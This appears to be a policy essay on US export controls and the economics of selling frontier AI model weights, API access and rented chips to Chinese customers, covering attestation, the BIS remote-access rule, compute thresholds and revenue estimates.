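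The usual way to protect weights on someone else's site is confidential computing. The seller delivers the weights encrypted. When the server starts, its processor reports what software it is running and signs the report with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip, a step called attestation. If the signature is valid and the software is the approved version, the seller's computer sends back the key that decrypts the weights. The weights are readable only inside protected areas of the hardware. The seller can end the service by refusing the next request for a key.

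A disconnected installation cannot make that request. The seller can supply keys that expire after a few months, which lets it end the service slowly, or permanent keys, which leave it no control. The seller also cannot monitor use unless the customer lets the seller's staff inspect the records.

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule in a public database of AI laws, set conditions for storing weights abroad. Server rooms could not have windows, and each site needed round-the-clock patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. The operator had to vet its staff, keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave. If someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, that connection could offer only a narrow service such as answering prompts. Extracting a one-terabyte model in six months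 would take about 63 kilobytes a second, equivalent to some 16,000 tokens a second, which a busy data centre could easily exceed. These measures suit a site whose operator wants to keep the weights safe. BIS offered no exception on these terms to any site in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, however well guarded.

A RAND study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security. Only the fifth is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and RAND expected that reaching it would take years and probably require help from government security agencies. The SL5 Task Force has since worked on designs for that level. RAND was considering developers that guard their own buildings, but after a sale to a rival government the likeliest thief is the buyer, which owns the building,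 employs the guards and can take its time dismantling the machines.

In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to a server. They built a device from ordinary parts for under $1,000, placed it between the server's processor and its memory, and used it to extract the keys that sign attestation reports. Anyone who holds such a key can make an unprotected machine look like an approved one, and the seller's computer would then send that machine the key to the weights. The researchers also showed that the attack undermined Nvidia's protections for AI chips. Intel and AMD, which made the processors, do not promise that their products will stop physical attacks of this kind.

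Manufacturers can make the next generation of hardware harder to open, and a seller could watch for stolen signing keys. But a small university team needed less than $1,000 to break in, and a state has specialised laboratories and time. A seller should therefore assume that a rival will probably obtain any locked weights kept in its building, perhaps after a delay. A partner government has the same physical access but more to lose by exploiting it, because it would also forfeit future models and chips. The terms agreed in the Gulf, where American companies plan large data centres, therefore matter a great deal.

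### The free alternative

A rival government can already get good models without buying any. In 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on an early Llama model from Meta. It was meant for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta's licence forbade military use, and the company called the work unauthorised, but the researchers had been able to download the model anyway. China did not gain much military power from this, though. The model was old and small, the team had added only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, and their paper did not show that any unit had used the chatbot.

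Later cases mostly involve Chinese models. In October 2025 Reuters described a military vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco that ran on DeepSeek, and found about a dozen army tenders that year that mentioned DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. These claims and tenders are better evidence of what institutions want than of what works in the field. They still suggest that the Chinese military now has domestic models it is willing to adopt, and that American open models matter less to it than they did in 2024.

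A serious objection to worrying about weight sales is that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are free, already in China and less likely to refuse requests, so banning the sale of an equally capable American model protects nothing and costs the seller money. The objection is right about most models. Selling China the weights of an American model about as good as K3 would add very little to what its army could download, and the exemption in 4E091 for weaker closed models rested on the same reasoning.

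Selling the newest closed models would give a rival abilities that open models lack, especially in long programming tasks and hacking. In the July Chrome test, the strongest American models could take full control of a target, which no open release could do at the time. An API account would give a rival some of that ability, with its use filtered and logged. The weights would give it everything at once, along with the best possible teacher model for training its own. Open models may be only months behind, but selling current weights would close the gap immediately.

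The answer depends on American developers keeping their best models closed. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security left open weights uncontrolled, partly because the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and promised to keep watching the risks. Washington has since shown little interest in restricting American open models. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that a White House testing scheme for powerful new models exempted open-weight models from US companies in August 2026. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. If an American company published the weights of a frontier model, Beijing could download the same file it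 would get from a sale, without a contract or payment.

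## Renting chips instead of buying models

A Chinese developer that cannot get an American model can rent American chips and train its own. Once training ends, it owns the weights, so no American company can close its account or read its requests.

Until November 2026, US law was much stricter about buying chips than about renting them. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary needed a licence to receive a server with advanced Nvidia chips, but not to rent an identical one from another company in Singapore.

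### How renting stayed outside export law

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and it confirmed this view in 2014. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS also took the view that a company could let foreigners use a program on its American server without exporting anything, as long as they could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Sellers of API access rely on the same reasoning.

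The reasoning works for most goods, because someone who runs a calculation on another company's computer can't resell the computer or build it into a missile. It works less well for AI chips, because customers only want the calculation, and they can keep the model they train. BIS began restricting China's purchases of advanced chips in October 2022 but left renting unrestricted for another four years.

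In May 2025, when BIS announced that it would drop the Diffusion Rule, it also warned exporters that they might need a licence if they knew a cloud company would use their chips to train models for Chinese weapons or military-intelligence work. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

The second step, in May 2026, concerned Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS's promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had left exporters unsure which older chip controls still applied. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that BIS confirmed the licence requirement for chips going to companies linked to China. Until further notice, BIS let genuine data centre operators keep using and servicing chips they already had. It also pointed exporters to its procedure for reporting their own violations, which the law firm took as a possible sign of stricter enforcement.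 The guidance was about who received the chips, so a Chinese company could still rent them from a Malaysian owner.

### Chinese customers in Southeast Asia

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, and the engineers planned to train a model there and take it home. That November the newspaper reported that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for the Shanghai company INF Tech to use. In both cases the chips stayed outside China and belonged to a non-Chinese company, so the arrangements appear to have been lawful.

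*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, of passing some of them to China. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped broker $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.

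No court has found that Megaspeed broke the law. In October 2025 Nvidia told the New York Times that its staff had visited several Megaspeed sites and found a small commercial cloud of the kind that US rules permitted. Those visits would be a good defence against a smuggling charge, since an inspector can count the servers in a Malaysian data centre. But they don't show who was using the servers remotely from China, and such use was legal at the time.

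Shortly before BIS published its new rule on renting, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't list Megaspeed as a reason.

### What the November rule requires

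The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November, before the public could comment. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

BIS put a condition on exports of the chips themselves, based on what the data centre will do with them, and did not declare that renting out a chip is an export. Suppose a Japanese operator orders 2,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that many developers used to train models from 2023, and plans to rent them to Alibaba. The American supplier now needs a licence if it has "knowledge" of the plan. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by asking no questions. BIS decides each application case by case, with no presumption that it will refuse.

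Four features make the test wider than it first looks:

- It covers customers whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in a D:5 country or Macau. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary therefore counts as Chinese.
- It covers indirect access, so the Japanese operator cannot avoid it by renting to a reseller that it knows will rent to Alibaba.
- It follows the chips after delivery. If the operator first serves Japanese carmakers and later switches to Alibaba, it needs a licence for the change, even if it bought the chips second-hand.
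- It has no exemption for small amounts of American content. Export law often ignores a foreign product with only a few American parts, but Morrison Foerster explains that this rule still covers the American chips inside a foreign-made server.

The rule applies only when a data centre supplies a "significant" volume of computing power to such customers, which means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). BIS adds together data centres that are "linked", meaning that they share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system, so an operator with three linked halls in Johor cannot avoid the rule by renting out just under the limit in each. It is less clear whether the operator must also add together the computing power it supplies to all its Chinese customers, because Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to supply to "companies" from the restricted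 countries, whereas Wiley describes supply to "an entity".

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat. This helps Chinese shopping and social media companies that serve foreign customers from foreign data centres. The exception will be hard to enforce, because the same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and only the operator or the customer would know.

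Data centres that were above the limit when the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". For an operator that needs new chips every year or two, losing future supplies could be worse than a fine. BIS also made claims about the legality of earlier deployments that served Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable, but they must worry any operator that relied on the 2009 opinion.

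Under the second part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS thinks the risk of diversion is higher there. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, as long as the exporter reports the shipments, which Stan says must be done monthly. The exemption applies only to the five-country requirement, so an American cloud company that wanted to rent 2,000 new chips in Malaysia to Alibaba would still need a licence because of the customer.

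### The threshold in chips

BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia gives the H100's speed as about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824, and a data centre crosses the 12,000,000 limit with its 759th H100. *美国纳管AI算力远程获取，海外数据中心出租算力将须许可*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, gives a figure of about 750. A data centre would reach the limit with fewer of the newer chips.

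| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Chips needed to cross the threshold | Servers of eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 759 | 95 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

Both Southeast Asian cases from 2025 would have exceeded the threshold. If the 300 servers in Malaysia held eight H100s each, their combined TPP was about 38 million, more than three times the threshold. Indosat's 2,300 Blackwell chips had a combined TPP of at least 83 million.

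A customer just under the limit could still do useful work. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model was based on 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with the same TPP. On 758 chips, those hours would take about five months. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour, renting the chips for a year would cost about $13 million. However, V3 dates from December 2024, and the $5.6 million excludes the experiments that came before the final run.

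A cluster of 758 H100s is too small to train a model at today's frontier. At 40 per cent of full speed, it would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size above which the old Diffusion Rule controlled a model's weights. The limit therefore seems sensible if the aim is to stop a Chinese company training a frontier model in one rented data centre.

The licensing rule works less well against a company that rents from many unrelated operators. Twenty data centres with 700 H100s each would provide 14,000 chips, and none would need a licence. The first stage of training is very hard to split this way because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Reinforcement learning is easier to divide because each site can generate attempts, which is most of the work, and send them back. BIS might treat data centres that a customer connects in this way as linked,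 but its definition seems to be written for networks run by the operator.

### Does API access count as compute?

The rule covers data centres that provide "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power". An American developer that answers requests from Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary uses a lot of chips on Alibaba's behalf, and BIS has said it wants to control computing power for running advanced models as well as for training them. 钛媒体 notes that the recommender exception does not cover training or running generative AI. A Chinese company that rents chips abroad to run its own chatbot is therefore covered once it passes the limit.

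API access is different because the customer doesn't control the chips and can't load its own model or choose what runs. The rule's title and stated purpose concern access to semiconductors, and Wiley's lawyers conclude that it narrows BIS's old position on hosted services without entirely overturning it. Selling a model's answers probably does not count as supplying compute, but a seller with many Chinese-owned customers would be wise to ask BIS about this during the comment period.

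Even if BIS took the opposite view, the effect would be limited, because a licence is needed only when someone exports chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. The rule does not cover chips that an American company buys and uses in the United States, so OpenAI or Google could serve a customer in Singapore from a data centre in Virginia. A Chinese company that rents chips located in the United States also seems to fall outside the new control, although the cloud company would have to consider sanctions and the older military rules.

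The volume would also have to be very large. In early 2025 DeepSeek disclosed that it had produced 168 billion tokens of answers in a day on about 1,800 H800s, which implies about 70 billion a day for 758 chips. Anthropic says Alibaba's covert use of Claude peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. That would be about 6 billion tokens at 2,000 per reply, or about 75 billion at Lambert's upper estimate of 25,000. This campaign, the largest copying effort Anthropic has described, would therefore reach 70 billion only on the highest estimate, though Claude may need more computing per token than DeepSeek's models.

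A data centre needs a licence to let Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary run Alibaba's own Qwen model on 800 rented H100s, but a seller probably needs none to provide the subsidiary with the same amount of work from an American model. The rule makes American models more attractive to Chinese companies abroad, which supporters of sales may welcome. It also gives Chinese developers who have lost their rented chips another reason to copy American models.

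### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill sponsored by Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, would let the Commerce Department regulate renting directly. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, after passing an earlier version in 2024, and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee. BIS issued the November rule without waiting for the Senate. According to CyberScoop, it based the rule on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the bill would amend.

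The 2018 act covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. The bill would add remote access, meaning use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere else. It would not itself forbid anything, but it would let BIS regulate rentals without tying each rule to the movement of a chip. Those rules could cover chips in American data centres, and BIS would have a stronger case against anyone who relied on the 2009 opinion.

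The bill could also affect API access. Commerce's June order against Fable and Mythos was open to challenge because using a model over the internet may not be an export. A law covering remote use of controlled items would partly solve this problem, but only if BIS added models to its control list, which has had no entry for them since November. Members of Congress who support the bill because of rented chips may not want to give Commerce power over everyone who uses ChatGPT abroad. The Senate could settle this by specifying which items the bill covers.

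### Too weak or too broad?

Critics who think the rule is too weak can point to its threshold and case-by-case review. 钛媒体's article on balance expects a lasting change, but it acknowledges that companies can still run models and train small ones below the limit, and that large cloud companies may be little affected if BIS refuses licences only to a few risky middlemen. Official policy on direct sales to China has also loosened. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has considered licences case by case for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100. A Chinese company that gets such a licence has less need to rent.

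Ownership is another weak point. The test depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a start-up whose Chinese founders have moved it to Singapore might pass, even if most of its engineers are still in Beijing. BIS tells data centres to check for direct and indirect ownership or control, but they earn money from the customers they are checking. A rental contract for several hundred chips is worth millions of dollars and someone must negotiate it, so it is harder to disguise than the false API accounts that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, but a front company could sign it.

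Bureaucracy Times questions the choice of countries. BIS did not publish evidence for each of the five, or show how much more smuggling the new licences would stop than better enforcement of the old rules would. The Southeast Asian countries are at least plausible choices, given the cases in Malaysia and Indonesia and the suspicions about Megaspeed. The public case against Brazil is much weaker. BIS says it will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it might respond with import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. Singapore was reviewing the rule in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

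*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), attributes the drafting of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI.) Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. This matters for enforcement because BIS must run a licensing system that other agencies designed, and its officials will decide what "significant" and "linked" mean in practice.

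Industry's objections are mostly about cost and uncertainty. In August, Wang (2026) warned in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* that such limits could add to the compliance burden on cloud companies in Southeast Asia. A local operator may now have to find out who ultimately owns each customer, track its Chinese customers' total use of computing power, and keep records to prove it. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest, and expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be important subjects for comments. Separation keeps an operator under the limit but can leave chips idle in one group while customers wait for chips in the other.

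钛媒体 expects cloud middlemen to lose more than Nvidia, because Nvidia has already been paid for the chips they bought. Total demand for chips may barely fall if other customers take over the capacity that Chinese companies give up. Nvidia's shares fell by 4.1 per cent on 16 November and Alibaba's American shares by 4 per cent, but the whole chip sector fell that day, so these falls are weak evidence of the rule's effect. Large American cloud companies may even gain, since they have compliance departments and do not need the five-country licence.

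### China's response

China's Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November, two days before the rule took effect, that it would take countermeasures if Washington acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, give Beijing a strong means of retaliation. In 2025 Beijing required licences to export several of these metals, and factories in other countries soon ran short.

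Chinese companies' other option is to use Chinese chips. 钛媒体 argues that the rule gives domestic chipmakers a protected market but not better chips, and that developers who switch also need new software and networks. The rule also tightens checks on foreign factories that make advanced chips for designers in restricted countries, so a Chinese company that designs its own AI chip will find it harder to have the chip made abroad.

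Moonshot's forecast of much slower releases without its foreign computing is the most specific estimate so far of what the rule could do, but it assumes that the company loses all of that capacity. The first evidence will come after 17 February, when existing data centres must have licences or risk their supply of new chips. If BIS grants most applications, Moonshot may lose very little.

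## What the sales would earn

In mid-November 2026, banks paused a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to use through a Singapore cloud company. ByteDance was meanwhile in advanced talks to spend about $500 million more on Microsoft's Azure cloud, mostly for OpenAI's models, according to *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026). A Chinese company that has trouble getting American chips can still pay to use American models, so the sellers have to decide whether the revenue justifies the sales.

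### The argument from revenue

A frontier model costs a great deal to develop and comparatively little to run for one more customer. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $17.5 billion, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It has also committed to spend about $895 billion, most of it on compute and infrastructure. If a Chinese retailer pays more for a model's answers than they cost to produce, the seller can spend the difference on chips for research. That brings the next model sooner and extends the seller's lead.

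The retailer also spends less on Chinese models, which leaves Chinese developers with less money for their own research. On this view, a ban reduces the American seller's income and protects its Chinese competitors in their home market. If one American company refuses to sell, the customer can still buy American models from a competitor. For example, Anthropic refuses to sell to ByteDance, but ByteDance buys OpenAI's models from Microsoft.

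All of this could be true and still not matter much. It depends on how much Chinese customers would pay.

### What Chinese customers pay now

Anthropic has given the clearest figures for revenue that a seller turned down. When it excluded majority-Chinese-owned groups in September 2025, an executive put the loss in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The following February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put it at "several hundred million dollars" in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). Amodei was defending the company's record on national security in a dispute with the Pentagon, so he had a reason to prefer the larger description. Neither statement specifies the period its figure covers.

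Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, an annual rate of $5.6 billion. If the loss was $300 million a year, the excluded customers had provided about 5 per cent of its revenue. If their spending had grown as fast as other customers', they would now be paying about $3.6 billion a year. That estimate is probably too high, because Chinese models have improved a lot since then and cost much less.

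OpenAI does not serve mainland China, but Microsoft has the right to sell OpenAI's models through Azure and sets its own policy on Chinese customers. The Next Web's *ByteDance is Microsoft’s biggest AI customer*, citing Bloomberg, says that ByteDance is on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services, mostly for OpenAI's models. Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent are also significant buyers. Holmes reported in *TikTok Spending Drove Microsoft’s Booming AI Business* that in March 2024 TikTok was already paying Microsoft nearly $20 million a month for OpenAI's models, close to a quarter of what Microsoft earned from reselling them.

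The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reports on the new contract, relying on two unnamed people with knowledge of the talks. OpenAI and Google have not said what the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent pay them.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate | $68 billion a year |
| OpenAI's revenue, at its rate in late September 2026 | Nearly $50 billion a year |
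| ByteDance's spending on Microsoft's AI and cloud services | Over $1 billion a year |
| Further ByteDance spending under discussion | About $500 million, period not reported |
| Revenue Anthropic gave up by excluding Chinese-owned groups | Several hundred million dollars, period not stated |

The OpenAI figure is the one the company gave investors, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI's annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, so the ByteDance contract would equal less than five days of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI would not receive the full amount, since Microsoft is the seller.

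Supporters of sales can fairly point out that Microsoft's AI revenue in China roughly tripled in the financial year to June 2025, a faster rise than in any other territory. Even so, China provided only about 1.5 per cent of Microsoft's total revenue in 2024.

### China's market for model access

Chinese customers use many tokens and pay very little for them. IDC, a market research firm, forecasts that the Chinese market for models sold as a cloud service will reach 40,000 trillion tokens in 2026 and bring in about 18.6 billion yuan ($2.7 billion at seven yuan to the dollar), or about 7 cents per million tokens. Anthropic and OpenAI together have over 40 times as much revenue.

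Companies in China bought 1,944 trillion tokens in 2025, 16 times as many as the year before, according to IDC data that Cheng reported in *How ByteDance’s Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China’s MaaS market*. The forecast implies another 20-fold rise. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) gives a much larger figure of 140 trillion tokens a day for early 2026, or more than 50,000 trillion a year without further growth. That figure probably includes tokens that companies use in their own apps without billing anyone.

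Competition keeps prices down. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would charge $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of its newest model. An American frontier model at $25 per million output tokens costs 50 times as much for output. Small American models are a fairer comparison, and the price gap with them is narrower, but a company that needs a model to sort customer complaints has no reason to pay for a frontier model.

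American sellers would therefore compete mainly for the hardest work, where they could charge more than the average Chinese price. If they won a tenth of the tokens at ten times that average, they would earn another $2.7 billion a year. ByteDance's spending shows that at least one Chinese company will pay for quality while selling cheap models of its own. An estimate of $3 billion a year for all American developers' sales to China is therefore generous but possible.

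### A break-even example

Suppose a developer's compute grows by a factor g every year, and sales to a rival state raise it by a fraction s. The developer then reaches each level of compute earlier by

Δt = ln(1 + s) / ln(g) years,

which is the time ordinary growth would take to add the same fraction. If compute grows fourfold a year and the sales add 5 per cent, the gain is 0.049 / 1.386 = 0.035 of a year, or 13 days.

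One way to reach 5 per cent is to assume that a single developer makes all $3 billion a year of sales to Chinese customers. Half of that pays for the chips that answer their requests, and the other $1.5 billion goes into compute for research, on which the developer already spends $30 billion a year. All these numbers are assumptions, including the fourfold growth. Giving one developer all the sales is very favourable to the seller, because several American companies would share the market. Under the same assumptions, the $500 million ByteDance contract alone would add 0.8 per cent, which is worth about two days.

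The table shows the days gained for other values.

| Extra compute from sales | Compute doubles each year | Compute grows fourfold | Compute grows sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 5% | 26 | 13 | 10 |
| 10% | 50 | 25 | 19 |
| 25% | 118 | 59 | 45 |

Slower growth makes the sales more valuable, because the same money buys more time. But to reach the bottom row, the developer would need $15 billion a year from Chinese customers, more than five times IDC's forecast for the whole market.

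Even the 13 days may be too many, because the leading developers can raise money more easily than they can get chips. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. OpenAI is raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so it could obtain $3 billion by selling about a quarter of one per cent of the company. A developer shut out of a large market would raise somewhat less, since investors pay for expected revenue. Anthropic paid much more for compute bought at short notice than under its long contracts, and it blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on those purchases. While chips are scarce, serving a new customer leaves fewer of them for the seller's own researchers.

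The 13 days the seller saves are 3.5 per cent of a year, so the rival saves more time than the seller if access to American models makes its AI developers more than 3.5 per cent faster over a year. For an engineer, that means saving 17 minutes in an eight-hour day. But a shortage of chips also holds Chinese developers back. If engineers' time accounts for a third of the delay, the engineers would have to be about 11 per cent faster, saving 50 minutes a day. The best American model could plausibly save a programmer that much on long coding tasks compared with a good Chinese model, though nobody has measured this inside a Chinese company.

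Copying a model through distillation could save far more time. By the same formula, a developer that cut its compute needs to a third this way would save over nine months. But Chinese developers already get much of that benefit through false accounts and resellers, so only the extra help from a legal contract should be counted.

The rival's gain also grows each year, while the seller's stays the same. As long as the sales add 5 per cent, the seller stays 13 days ahead of where it would otherwise have been. A rival that works 3.5 per cent faster gains 13 days in the first year and another 13 in the second. This favours the opponents of sales, but it depends on the simple assumption that compute alone sets how good the seller's models are. If the extra chips also speed up the seller's research, its gain grows too.

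Sales to customers that do not build models, such as airlines, give Chinese AI developers almost nothing, so such sales are a net gain in the AI race even if they are worth only two days to the seller. But known customers such as ByteDance and Tencent do build models, and the companies most willing to pay for the best American models are often the ones that can learn the most from them.

### Profit for the seller, risk for everyone else

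The break-even example counts only progress in AI. A customer buys a model because it expects to gain more than it pays, so the buyer's economy gains more than the seller earns. A programmer who spends $2,000 a year on tokens and saves $10,000 worth of time adds only $2,000 to the seller's revenue. Much of the remaining $8,000 does the United States no harm. A delivery company that wastes less fuel poses no military threat, and American consumers may get cheaper goods. The gain counts against the sale where the two states compete, as in naval engineering.

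Microsoft and OpenAI already disagree about who should bear the risk. Microsoft earns the money from ByteDance and the other Chinese customers, but OpenAI would suffer most if one of them used its models' answers to train a competitor. OpenAI has complained to Microsoft that Chinese firms are distilling its models, and a report in October said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had used GPT-6 Astra to train new models. The Information's report does not accuse ByteDance of distillation. Microsoft says that it monitors use automatically and sells only to established companies, but according to The Next Web it does not watch Chinese customers more closely than others.

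The public is in much the same position as OpenAI, except that it has no contract with anyone. Suppose the sales bring a developer $1.5 billion a year after the cost of serving the customers. If they also raised the yearly chance of a $150 billion loss, such as from a large cyberattack, by one percentage point, the expected loss would cancel that profit. The change in probability could be far smaller or larger, and nobody has a good estimate. But the seller would keep the profit and pay only a fraction of the loss, so it would keep selling well past the point where the country lost more than it gained. Washington takes a share of the revenue from some chip sales to China, but it collects only ordinary taxes on sales of model access.

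The company does bear some of the harm to the public. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises the risks that Anthropic listed in October when it filed to sell shares to the public. They include regulatory action, damage to its reputation and lost business if it fails, or seems to fail, to keep foreign state actors from misusing its technology. Microsoft faced a mild version of this within a day of the report about ByteDance, when members of Congress asked it for a briefing (CNA, *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance*, 2026).

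Anthropic's refusal shows that a company can give up the profit. However, it lost several hundred million dollars, and the customers it turned away could go to Microsoft, OpenAI or Google. A company that refuses alone loses all the revenue but gives the public only part of the protection. That is an argument for holding all sellers to one rule, whether it allows the sales or forbids them.

### What Chinese developers would lose

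American sales would take some income from Chinese developers, but probably from those that can best afford to lose it. Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, had nearly half of the Chinese market by volume in 2025, followed by Alibaba Cloud and Baidu's cloud arm, according to CnTechPost's *IDC expects China's token consumption to surge 20-fold in 2026* (2026). If American sellers took a fifth of the $2.7 billion market, Chinese providers would together lose about $540 million a year. ByteDance and Alibaba earn most of their money from advertising and shopping, and could cover their share without cutting research. The loss would hurt smaller developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai more, because they depend more on selling model access.

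Those smaller developers also compete for customers outside China, where American companies are already free to sell. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson 2026) reports that the American start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek to cut costs, and that Coinbase and Shopify have used Chinese models. This doesn't always earn Chinese developers money, because a company can run an open-weight model on its own machines without paying the developer, but it does put pressure on American prices. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue, which is at least comparable to everything it says it gave up by leaving the Chinese market. Nolan suggests that cheaper competitors may have been the cause. An American developer that wanted to reduce its Chinese competitors' income would probably achieve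 more by cutting prices in countries such as India or Brazil than by selling in China.

### Beijing's limits on foreign models

Permission from Washington would not be enough to give American developers access to the whole Chinese market. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer chatbots to the public in mainland China to follow the state's content rules. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The regulator can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules, and China's internet filters already block ChatGPT. To sell to Chinese consumers, an American developer would have to train its model to give the answers Beijing requires on subjects such as Taiwan and Tiananmen, and few American companies could do that without a political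 backlash at home.

The measures do not apply to a company that uses a model internally and does not offer it to anyone in mainland China. Microsoft's customers can therefore use OpenAI models over the internet that run in data centres in places such as Singapore. Under its agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft does not run the models in its own data centres near Beijing and Shanghai, because someone might steal them.

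That restriction rules out most government business. CnTechPost reports that Chinese government bodies and large enterprises prefer private deployment, which an American company could offer only by putting its model weights in China.

Beijing could also close the part of the market that is open now. In its October filing, Anthropic warned investors that China might respond to American restrictions by limiting access to American models or demand for them. The government could remove many potential customers without passing a law, simply by telling state-owned companies to buy Chinese models. The safest income for an American seller comes from Chinese companies' business abroad, such as TikTok, whose users are all outside mainland China.

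## Dependence, leverage and engagement

Sales to Chinese customers would earn American developers too little to settle the argument, so supporters also point to what the sales might do to China. They make four claims, which people often run together:

- Washington can put pressure on a buyer that depends on an American model by threatening to cut it off.
- A country that can buy good models will put less effort into building its own.
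- Countries that depend on each other's goods are less likely to go to war.
- Trade keeps officials in contact, which makes it easier for them to discuss the dangers of AI.

Any of these could be true without the others. Threatening to cut buyers off even conflicts with the hope that they will stop building their own models, because a buyer that takes the threat seriously has a good reason to keep building.

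### Where the claims come from

The economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) is the classic account of trade as a means of pressure. It studies how Nazi Germany came to dominate its smaller neighbours. Hirschman distinguished the supply effect, in which trade brings in goods that make a state stronger, from the influence effect, in which a state can threaten to stop trading. In 1938 Bulgaria sent more than half of its exports to Germany but bought only about 1 per cent of Germany's exports. Germany could therefore easily have stopped trading with Bulgaria, which had no quick replacement for the German market.

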